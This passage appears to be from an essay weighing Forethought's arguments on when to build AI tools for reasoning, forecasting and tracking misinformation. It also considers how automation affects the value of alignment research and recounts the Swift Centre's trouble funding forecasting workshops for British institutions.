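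Forethought answers that some preparation happens at human speed and will not get much faster. Researchers can collect examples of wise decisions now, or record their discussions so that AI systems can later learn how researchers work. Small organisations can publish independent tests of reasoning tools, which may cost less than building rival tools and would give larger companies a reason to make theirs more truthful. On forecasting, Forethought thinks enough people already want to invest, and suggests work on data instead, including models trained only on old text. These answers make a better case for a few specialised projects than for another general forecasting product.

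Waiting is riskier for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible groups are more likely to have. Once automation makes computing power the main requirement, a propagandist with enough money could build a convincing imitation just as easily.

Automation also reduces the value of some of today's direct risk work. If AI systems can soon run many alignment experiments cheaply, less is lost when an engineer skips a year of those experiments than the current staff shortage suggests. A critic therefore can't assume that AI will take over tool-building but leave the value of alignment research unchanged.

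Companies are least likely to fill the gap in adoption where customers are slow and contracts are small. British institutions wanted workshops, but the Swift Centre's director found no one to pay for them. The director adds in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that the centre could not even raise the six months of funding it needed to get through the institutions' purchasing process. Helping officials use forecasts takes knowledge of government more than skill in machine learning. Someone who does that job probably would not otherwise have been an alignment researcher, but might well have been useful in AI governance.
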